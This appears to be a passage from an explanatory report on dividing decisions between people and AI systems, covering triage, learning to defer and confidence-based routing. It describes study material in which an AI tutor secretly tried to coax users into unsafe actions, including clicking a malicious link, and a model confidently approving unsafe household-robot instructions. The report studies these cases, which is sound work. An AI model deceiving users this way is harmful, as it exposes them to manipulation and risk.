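If each party takes the cases it is better at, the expected number of errors is 1.2 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 5.7. The AI is better on average, but giving the person only ten cases removes 2.5 of the AI's 8.2 expected errors.

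The figure of 5.7 assumes that people spend no more effort on each remaining case than before. But the AI has taken over at least 60 cases, and people can use the time saved on the rest. Suppose there is time for 100 readings and different readers make independent errors. A majority vote of three readers would be wrong on about 6% of the ten hard cases and 3% of the 30 middle ones. Having three people read each of the ten hard cases and 23 of the middle ones takes 99 readings. If the AI decides the other seven middle cases, the expected number of errors falls to about 3.2. Real readers share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

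Using more readers also changes the triage scores. It makes no difference who decides the middle cases when there is one reader, but with three readers the score for those cases falls to about −7, so people should decide as many of them as they have time for.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that for any fixed model, the best rule compares the expected human error with the expected model error on each case. If people have time for only a limited share of cases, they should take those where their advantage over the model is largest. Nobody knows these expected errors for a new case, so in practice a second model has to learn the rule from past cases.

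### Triage in eye screening

Raghu and colleagues tested their approach on photographs of the back of the eye, used to decide which patients needed a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, damage from high blood sugar that can cause blindness. Many doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a diagnosis, which the researchers treated as correct. The separate grades let them work out what would happen if several doctors looked at each photograph the algorithm did not decide.

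Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%. The rate fell to about 4% when the algorithm decided every case, and to about 3.5% with triage. These results are from 2019, and a stronger algorithm would probably leave fewer photographs on which a doctor could help. The 3.5% may also be slightly too low, because the researchers tried different shares of automation on the same photographs.

To estimate the triage score, the researchers trained one small neural network to predict when the algorithm would be wrong and another to predict when doctors would disagree. They also tried a simpler score, *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the algorithm's estimate of the chance that the patient needs a referral. This score is highest when *m* is 0.5, so it sends the algorithm's least certain cases to doctors, regardless of how well doctors judge those cases. It still beat both full automation and doctors alone, but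 the two networks did better.

An ideal ranking, based on the measured error rates of the doctors and the algorithm on each photograph, gave much larger gains than these. Better predictions could close part of this gap. For example, disagreement is an imperfect sign of human error, because doctors who all make the same mistake agree. Raghu and colleagues suggest that improving triage may now be worth more than improving diagnosis. But the ideal ranking also uses the agreed diagnosis, which a real rule would not have, so it probably overstates the possible gains.

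### When a machine's errors count for more

An organiser may consider a machine's error worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a weight, λ. The algorithm should then decide a case only if its weighted error, λ*g*, is less than the person's error, *f*.

In the example of 100 cases, someone who had to automate either every case or none would reject the AI once λ exceeded 10.5/8.2, or about 1.3. If they could divide the cases, they would let the AI decide the 60 easy ones until λ reached 5. If an algorithm never erred on some recognisable group of cases, it should decide those cases however large λ was.

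The eye study seemed to contain such a group. When the researchers ranked the photographs by the two networks' predictions, the algorithm made no errors on the first 44%. When they ranked them by the algorithm's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the first 35%. The error-free groups were smaller in a second collection with less reliable diagnoses. There, one of three trained versions of the error predictor placed two mistakes early in its ranking, which cut the average error-free share from 24% to 10%.

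A machine that makes no errors in a sample may still have a small error rate, and a large λ magnifies it. With λ at 100, a true error rate of 0.1% counts as 10%, which equals the human error rate on the easy cases in the example.

### Learning to defer

Raghu and colleagues built the diagnostic algorithm first and then worked out how to divide the cases. Learning to defer instead takes the person into account during training. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) from rejection learning, an older method in which a model can leave a case undecided but receives a fixed penalty each time. They replaced the fixed penalty with the error of the person who takes over. If that person is equally good at every case, the two methods are equivalent.

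One example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on criminal records and health insurance data, with simulated decision-makers who had information that the model lacked. In one test, they made the simulated person less accurate overall than the model by reversing 30% of the person's decisions about a particular group, such as younger defendants. The best combinations of person and model were still more accurate than either alone, because the model handed the person more cases from the group the person judged well. On the criminal records, handing over roughly the first 40% of cases improved accuracy.

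Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to train one model to do both jobs. It treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model assigns a probability to each answer, including "defer", and these add up to 1. For each training case, the penalty is

−log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of "defer"),

where the second term applies only if the expert was right. Suppose that an expert has a chance *e* of being right on some kind of case, and that answer *i* is correct with probability η. With enough data, the model learns to give answer *i* a probability of η/(1 + *e*) and "defer" a probability of *e*/(1 + *e*). "Defer" therefore wins when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. If those chances are 90% and 70%, for example, "defer" gets 0.47 and the best answer gets 0.37.

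Training the model and the deferral rule together helps most when the model is simple or data are scarce, because the model can use its limited capacity on the cases the expert won't decide. Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with one that estimates the model's and the expert's confidence separately, as Raghu and colleagues had done. Their simulated expert classified five of ten categories of picture perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate estimates reached 62.3%. With the full 50,000, the advantage was only about one percentage point, averaged over simulated experts who knew different numbers of categories.

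Either method can produce a system that is less fair than either the machine or the person alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested how much more often harmless tweets were flagged as offensive when they were in African-American English. The difference in false-alarm rates was 0.23 for the model and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but it rose to 0.45 when the separate-confidence method divided the tweets between them. An organiser therefore needs to check error rates for each affected group after dividing the cases, even if the machine's and the person's separate error rates looked acceptable.

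### How many examples the rule needs

Learning to defer requires a record of an expert's answers alongside the correct ones, and few professionals have answered enough cases to provide it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) compares several learning-to-defer systems, which used 50,000 labels per expert for everyday pictures and 8,000 for skin lesions. Most of these labels were simulated.

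Their alternative uses an existing model and needs no further training. It applies conformal prediction, which turns the model's output into a set of plausible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The system accepts the answer if the set contains only one, and otherwise sends the case to the expert who has been best at telling those particular answers apart. For instance, a skin specialist who often confuses two kinds of mole would not receive cases where those two are the plausible answers.

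This simpler method used 1,500 labels per expert on the everyday pictures. Bary and colleagues estimate that the strongest learning-to-defer system would need about 11,000 to 26,000 to beat it reliably, depending on how the system was trained. With all 50,000 labels, that system was about 0.3 points more accurate on average, but it sent every picture to a person, while the simpler method sent about half to two-thirds.

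The saving comes from assuming that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same correct answer. That assumption would be wrong for a radiologist who spots large tumours easily but misses small ones. A trained rule can learn such differences if it has enough examples.

Even a large record of an expert's accuracy may go out of date within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that takes account of whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time, it outperformed standard learning to defer.

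The system can learn about the expert only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that they have recovered. This is a form of the selective labels problem, which the organiser creates by dividing the work. Sending a small random sample of cases to both the expert and the system would keep both records up to date, but would take some extra human time.

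### Cases that look identical to the algorithm

The methods so far estimate whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead looks for groups of cases that algorithms can't tell apart, then tests whether an expert can.

The method starts with a class of models, such as all the products a hospital might buy. A group of cases is "indistinguishable" if, within it, the predictions of every model in the class have almost no covariance with the outcome. If the expert's judgements do vary with the outcome within the group, the expert is contributing something those models do not, which may be private information or a better way of reading the same data.

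The next step is to fit a simple formula for each group that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. If the judgement has no linear relationship with the outcome, its weight in the formula is zero. Alur and colleagues prove that the formula's squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

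They tried the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists did no better than the algorithms overall. But there were 148 patients, or 29.6%, for whom all eight algorithms gave a positive result, and some of these patients did not have the condition. The reported rates imply the following counts:

| | Collapsed lungs detected (of 106) | Other patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Correct answers (of 148) |
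|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. They used a correlation measure that scores anyone who says yes to every patient as zero. Counting correct answers is less favourable to the radiologists, since handing the whole group to one of them would gain at most one correct answer and could lose nine. Radiologist 1 correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 collapsed lungs.

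The radiologists' judgements still contain information. Before any radiologist gives a judgement, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. If radiologist 1 says no, the chance falls to 49%. That is too high to send the patient home, but the difference could help a hospital choose whom to examine again. An expert can therefore know something the algorithm does not and still be the wrong person to make the final decision.

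In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, while the best group of human judges was right 67.3%. Yet among photographs for which the algorithm gave similar predictions, people's guesses still helped to predict which groups had succeeded. People saw the whole photograph, so a model that analysed the image directly might capture some of the information their guesses added.

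### Handing over whole categories

A person who defers to a machine on whole categories of cases can't send it only the ones it is good at. A traveller might hand over all personal trips and keep all business trips, without knowing which flights the AI will book well. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* how to design an AI for someone who delegates this way and does not review its choices.

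In their model, the person and the machine see different facts about each case. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and the person must either keep or hand over the whole category. They assume the person knows who does better on average in each category. In one of their examples, a shopping agent has to decide the highest price worth paying. The buyer knows their own needs, and the agent knows the state of the market.

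In these terms, their numerical example has four kinds of need and four states of the market, all equally common. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen price and the correct one.

| Buyer's need | Correct price in market states 1 to 4 | Buyer's loss | General agent's loss | Specialised agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 0, 8, 40, 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
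| C | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| D | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average, working alone | | 204 | 202 | 268 |

The general agent's only input is the state of the market, so it chooses the average correct price in each column. In state 1, that price is (8 + 0 + 40 + 8)/4 = 14. The buyer hands A, B and D to the agent and keeps C, where their own loss is zero. The average loss for the pair is 54.5.

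The designer can do better by ignoring need C, since the buyer will never delegate it. In state 1, the specialised agent chooses (8 + 0 + 8)/3 = 5.3. This agent does worse than the general agent when each has to handle everything, but the average loss falls to 5.3 when the buyer keeps C. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the advantage of designing for delegation can be arbitrarily large.

Someone who can't redesign an AI can still apply this when choosing between products. The relevant score is each product's accuracy on the categories of cases they plan to hand over, and the product with the best overall score may be less accurate on those.

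It is hard for a designer to choose which categories the machine should serve. With 20 categories there are over a million possible sets, and Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Efficient methods exist for some simpler versions, such as when only a few relevant facts are visible to one party but not the other.

A more practical approach is to release a general agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. Performance never gets worse from one round to the next, but the process can stop at a poor design. In one example with four categories, it ends with an agent that people use for two of them, although the best agent would be used for only one of the other two. In simulations where the correct action was a weighted sum of the facts, the results came close to the best possible as the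 number of facts grew.

The delegation experiments with photographs give reason to doubt that people who delegate know whether they or the machine is better in each category. People may also prefer to keep control. Greenwood and colleagues explain how to add such preferences to the model, but their results may not hold once these are included.

Different users will also hand over different categories of cases, so an agent designed for one may work badly for another. Alur and colleagues show that a single predictor can be close to the best available for all of them if each user follows a fairly simple rule for when to rely on it. One doctor might ignore it for patients over 65, for example, and another for patients with high blood pressure. If users' choices follow no pattern, the designer would need a predictor that is the best possible for every group of patients, which no realistic amount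 of data can provide.

A company may also want people to use its agent as much as possible. In a version of the model with two categories, Greenwood and colleagues find many situations where a company could get people to delegate both, even though an agent specialised in one would help those people more. People still gain from delegating each category, because they will use an agent only if it beats their own judgement. Heavy use therefore shows that an agent is better than people working alone, provided they judge this correctly, but a different design might have helped them much more.

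## How well routing by confidence works with language models

The easiest rule for dividing cases uses the AI's confidence in each answer, which most AI systems can already supply. The AI keeps the cases where its confidence is above some threshold, and a person decides the rest. Three linked studies tested this rule on language models, with people recruited online. Jain and colleagues used it to check facts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting a deceptive chatbot, and Shi and colleagues tried it on questions related to AI safety. Rishub Jain co-led the first study, at Google DeepMind, and directed the other two, so the three are not independent replications.

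| Task | Questions scored | AI alone | People alone | Best routing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Varied tasks | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Safety tasks | 3,163 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The figures for people are based on the most common answer among several raters working without help from the AI. The last row covers the questions Shi and colleagues kept for testing, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI.

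### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold is useful only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a confidence score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect one. The bail algorithm's score of 71% was an AUROC of 0.71.

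Calibration is a separate property, as an invented example shows. Three AI systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person is right on 70% of any group of these questions.

| AI system | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | Best score with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80% on all 100 | 80 | yes | 0.50 | 80 |
| Informative | 96% on 50, 64% on 50 | 48 and 32 | yes | 0.75 | 83 |
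| Overconfident | 99% on 50, 95% on 50 | 48 and 32 | no | 0.75 | 83 |

With the informative system, the person answers the 50 lower-confidence questions and gets 35 right, whereas the AI would have got 32. The uniform system is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its questions, so the organiser must hand over all of them or none. The overconfident system is badly calibrated but just as useful as the informative one if the organiser sets the threshold between 95% and 99%.

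Engineers can often fix a model's calibration by adjusting its stated confidence to match how often it was right in the past. This rarely improves discrimination, because it leaves the cases ranked in much the same order. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 decisions with an average confidence of 97%, but was right only 53% of the time. Rescaling removed almost all of this overconfidence, but the AUROC, which measures discrimination, went from 0.64 to 0.62.

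When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, people who take over its low-confidence questions will spend much of their time on ones it had already got right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROC, a measure of this separation, is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. It simulates a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

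Even when the AI's confidence discriminates well between its right and wrong answers, routing helps only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. Suppose the person in the example is right on 80% of the questions where the informative system is confident and 60% of the others. The person's overall score is still 70, but routing now scores 78 (48 from the AI and 30 from the person), which is worse than using the AI alone.

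### Where the fact-checking gain came from

The AI in the fact-checking study was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers had trained to search the web, select quotations, reason about them and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict.

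This score had both properties required for routing, because the AI's accuracy fell as its confidence fell, and people's accuracy fell more slowly. People were therefore 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. However, routing beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds up to about 74%, and it worked again when the researchers later collected new ratings. The new ratings are a good check on the human side of the result but a weaker check on the threshold, because the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same.

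### Why the gain almost disappeared on other tasks

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on eight sets of questions, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles, web research, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers set thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest, which avoids the weakness in the fact-checking study.

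The best rules added a net four correct answers out of 952, three on web-research questions and one on a science question. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small improvement, so the result is compatible with a slight benefit or none.

One reason for the poor result is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Given the two accuracies, the AI must have been right and people wrong on roughly 28%. To match the AI alone, a routing rule would therefore have to send people more than three times as large a share of the first group as of the second.

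The AI's confidence did not identify the 8.9%, even though the best version of the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 across the question sets. That counts as "excellent" under a convention that *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) follows. However, part of that score may come from telling hard sets from easy ones, which doesn't help anyone choose between questions of the same kind. The questions on which the AI's confidence was low were also hard for people. On 122 test questions with especially low confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 35.2% of the time. In the fact-checking study, people had led by more than ten points on the corresponding group.

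On the deception transcripts, confidence did not separate correct judgements from incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues tried 39 versions of the confidence score, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. One rescaled version had an average gap of only five percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.52.

People could also have helped most on these transcripts. In one set, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to do something unsafe. People caught attempts to coax out personal information that the AI missed, and the AI caught suspicious links that people missed. Routing by the type of threat might have made use of this difference, but the AI's confidence did not reflect it.

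### More opportunity, but little more gain

To find tasks on which people would have more to add, Shi and colleagues kept only benchmarks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so their results do not show how often such tasks occur in practice. Over all 3,957 questions, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and panels of three people would have scored 78.0%, while Sonnet alone scored 65.3%.

The researchers then tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–AI pairing. For each one they used whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which biases the results in favour of routing. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI. This is a demanding comparison, because an organiser may not know in advance which is better on a given question set.

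Routing also produced some gains that the average does not show. With all the test questions pooled, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people beat Sonnet alone by about one point and people alone by more than three. Perfect routing would have beaten Sonnet by 12 points, so the routing rules achieved less than a tenth of the possible improvement.

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With confidence only modestly able to separate right answers from wrong ones, some learned rules left nearly every question to the AI. A threshold fitted for Gemini left 98% of questions with the model. Another rule, which used both the person's and Gemini's confidence, assigned every question to Gemini and so missed all 418 that only people had answered correctly.

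Confident errors were a particular problem. One set of questions asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. On 39 unsafe instructions that people correctly refused, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers gave the same wrong response. The researchers measured confidence by this agreement, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. These cases had the highest possible confidence, so any threshold that sent them to a person would have sent every other case too.

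Two alternatives to stated confidence did no better. The researchers trained several predictors on the internal activations of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to estimate when its answers were wrong, but none consistently beat the better of the person and the model. They also asked a language model to assign each question to the person or the AI based on its content, using patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as people's advantage at spotting manipulation. On average this scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. An organiser should therefore be wary of relying on a list of human strengths drawn from other tasks.

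Some disagreements contain usable signs of who is right. In a set of questions about world cultures, judges marked each of several proposed answers true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true and people disagreed with it, people were right on 96 questions and Sonnet on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right on 133 and people on 20. Using people's answers only when Sonnet marked more than one true would have raised accuracy on this set by about six points, compared with 1.5 points from the best confidence rules. The researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, and it depends on a quirk of the benchmark, where 93% of questions have exactly one true answer. But the number of answers Sonnet marks true is visible before the outcome is known, and an organiser could look for similar patterns in their own records.

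### Helping people with the cases they receive

If an AI passes its hardest cases to people, it can still help with them. All three research teams tested ways of doing so. Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten separate groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the average scores of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
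|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but they also accepted many of its mistakes. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this over-reliance, and showing only a verdict and a confidence score also caused it. Showing a verdict alone did not significantly increase errors.

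The quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They showed raters what the AI had found without its conclusion, and this remained useful on many sentences where the conclusion was wrong. Neither search results alone nor a "debate" display, in which the AI argued for both possible verdicts, made much difference. Raters who saw the debate scored 64.9%, perhaps because it was so long that they ignored it.

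The researchers next collected enough ratings with quotations to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and routing with these ratings reached 91.3% accuracy overall. Unassisted raters reached 89.3%, but the comparison is not quite fair because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again, so many had more practice than the unassisted raters.

### When practice changes what helps

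A final round of the fact-checking study suggests that practice explains much of that two-point difference. In that round, unassisted raters individually scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Raters with quotations had scored only one point higher, 75.1%, in the round that produced the 91.3%.

When the researchers compared displays again with these more experienced raters, quotations no longer helped significantly. Routing reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Showing raters the AI's confidence and full output lowered their individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and routing with those ratings reached only 88.9%.

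Practice may not be the whole explanation, since weaker raters may have been less likely to return. Either way, a display that helps new staff can become useless or harmful once the people using it are better at the job. Routing still worked, because people still did better than the AI on the sentences they received.

Better motivation may have a similar effect. In one test, Jain and colleagues offered raters double pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Raters with quotations scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The bonus did not stop raters from following the AI's wrong verdicts either.

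### Candidate answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 low-confidence questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. People tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

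The researchers also had the AI split each question into subtasks, answer the ones on which it was confident, leave the others to a person, and then combine the results. This helped with web research, where a person can look up one missing fact at a time, but the method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one, a tutor talking about gardening was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI produced ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

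Shi and colleagues revised both methods. They showed three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's confidence, and required each subtask to serve the overall question. People's accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors:

| Form of help | AI | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | With help |
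|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People became more accurate on questions the AI got right, so the overall average hid their loss of accuracy on questions it got wrong. This is a bad trade for a routing scheme, which needs people for the questions the AI gets wrong and could have left many of the others to the AI.

Some of the lost corrections may have other causes. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people at random. The AI that produced the help could not search the web, although the versions the researchers scored on factual questions could. This probably contributed to a 26-point fall in accuracy on web-research questions when people saw candidate answers. Still, the pattern fits the fact-checking study, where seeing the AI's reasoning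 and verdicts made raters less accurate on the cases it got wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest testing their tasks with evidence but no verdict, or asking people to answer before they see any advice.

### What to measure in a pilot

An organiser considering a confidence threshold should first have the AI and the people who would do the work answer the cases that fall below it, without seeing each other's answers. If the people are not clearly more accurate on those cases, the threshold has no purpose, however good the AI's confidence score looks.

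A pilot needs more cases than many organisers expect. Suppose that people are 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on cases below the confidence threshold, as in the fact-checking study, and that only one of the two is right on 40% of those cases. The pilot then needs about 260 low-confidence cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 15% of cases fall below the threshold, the AI would have to process about 1,700 cases to find them. People should also answer a random sample of the remaining cases, since that is the only way to discover errors the AI makes with high confidence, like those on the robot instructions.

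The threshold also needs testing on cases that weren't used to choose it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which chooses a threshold that guarantees a limit on the AI's error rate for the cases it keeps. The guarantee allows for the size of the sample. If the AI makes 20 errors in 500 such cases, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 6%. Such a guarantee doesn't cover whether people do better on the cases they receive, so it can't replace the comparison below the threshold.

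Calibration and discrimination should be measured separately for each kind of case. After Shi and colleagues rescaled their models' confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points when all the question sets were pooled, but 14 to 18 points within a single set. Someone whose work resembles one of those sets would face the larger gap.

If people will see anything from the AI, the pilot should randomly assign some of them to a group that sees nothing from it. The results should show people's accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, along with the time they took. In the safety study, some forms of help made people much slower without making them more accurate.

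Small differences in data handling can reverse such a comparison. Shi and colleagues found that one of their unassisted panels had about seven answers per question while the assisted panels had about three, and the extra votes alone made the unassisted group look better. On another set of questions, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none from people working with subtasks. That error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

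## Whether highlighting confident AI predictions improves deference

Under routing, the AI decides some cases without the person. A milder approach leaves every decision with the person but shows them how confident the AI is, in the hope that they will defer when its confidence is high.

"Better deference" could mean that people follow the AI more often, that they follow it more often when it is right, or that they make more accurate decisions. A display can achieve one of these without the others. Suppose that a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and that the AI is right on 60 of them. These are invented results:

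| | Without the AI's confidence | With the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI | 40 | 80 |
| Follows it when it is right (60 questions) | 30 | 50 |
| Follows it when it is wrong (40 questions) | 10 | 30 |
| Correct final answers | 60 | 60 |

The person follows the AI twice as often and accepts much more of its good advice, but they also accept 20 more of its mistakes, so they are no more accurate.

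### Shaded answers

In one experiment, following the AI more often was associated with lower accuracy. For *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, as in their earlier study. Each participant classified 192 pictures, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half saw every category shaded green, with darker shades where the AI was more confident. The rest saw only the AI's top answer. Each participant worked with one of three AI classifiers, which differed in quality.

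| AI classifier | Effect of shading on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as accurate | no significant effect | +41% |
| More accurate than people | +14% | −30% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If someone would otherwise be right 75% of the time, shading would lower their accuracy to about 70% with the worst classifier and raise it to about 77% with the best.

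The researchers suspect that shading did harm with the least accurate classifier because its confidence was also the worst calibrated. They could not test this, since accuracy and calibration varied together. The shaded display also revealed the AI's second and third choices, so confidence may not explain the whole effect. The small effects on accuracy are less certain than they look because each group had only 20 to 24 people and the reported analysis adjusts for how distorted the pictures were but not for differences between participants.

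### When the confidence label is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied misleading confidence more directly. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles.

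The AI's confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles, which in this study meant it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. On seven others it was miscalibrated, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. The paper's abstract gives these gains as "+20%" and "+2%", but they are percentage points, not relative increases.

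The comparison exaggerates what better calibration would achieve. The study treated a puzzle as calibrated if the AI's confidence label happened to match whether its answer was right. Even a properly calibrated AI gets some high-confidence answers wrong, and those would count as miscalibrated here. The calibrated and miscalibrated conditions also used different puzzles, in a fixed order, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Every participant saw confidence labels, so the study can't show whether labels are better than no labels.

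Fregosi and colleagues found that people took the confidence labels seriously. They measured how often people rejected correct advice using an odds ratio, which is above 1 when people reject such advice more often than they accept it. The ratio was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice. A similar ratio for accepting wrong advice, among people who had been right at first, was 0.46 at high confidence and 0.14 at low confidence. People therefore usually kept a right answer even when the AI was confident and wrong, and the greater risk was that they would ignore correct advice labelled low-confidence.

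An AI's confidence does not always persuade people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people can wrongly reject an AI's confident accusations.

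### A large fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared showing people an AI's prediction with letting the AI decide. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the AI's estimate of the chance that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own estimate on a slider. An estimate above 50% counted as "true". Participants learned the correct answer after each statement and earned more for accurate estimates.

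The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, used without web access. The researchers sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group, so the displayed estimates were calibrated.

In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with the AI's estimate shown every time. The researchers used their answers to calculate V(*x*), people's accuracy when the estimate was *x*. Anyone who simply followed the AI would have an accuracy of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever was larger.

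Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, the AI's predictions were most reliable, but people under-responded to them and would have done better to follow them.

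If accuracy depends only on the probability people see, V also predicts their accuracy with other displays. V is 73% at an estimate of 24%, 64% at 57%, and 79% at 81%. If a mixture of statements with estimates of 24% and 81% averages 57%, people who see the separate estimates should be right about 76% of the time, compared with 64% for people who see only the average. The same pattern held along the whole curve, so hiding detail from people was never expected to make them more accurate.

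The researchers tested these predictions in September 2024 on another 2,000 people, who judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
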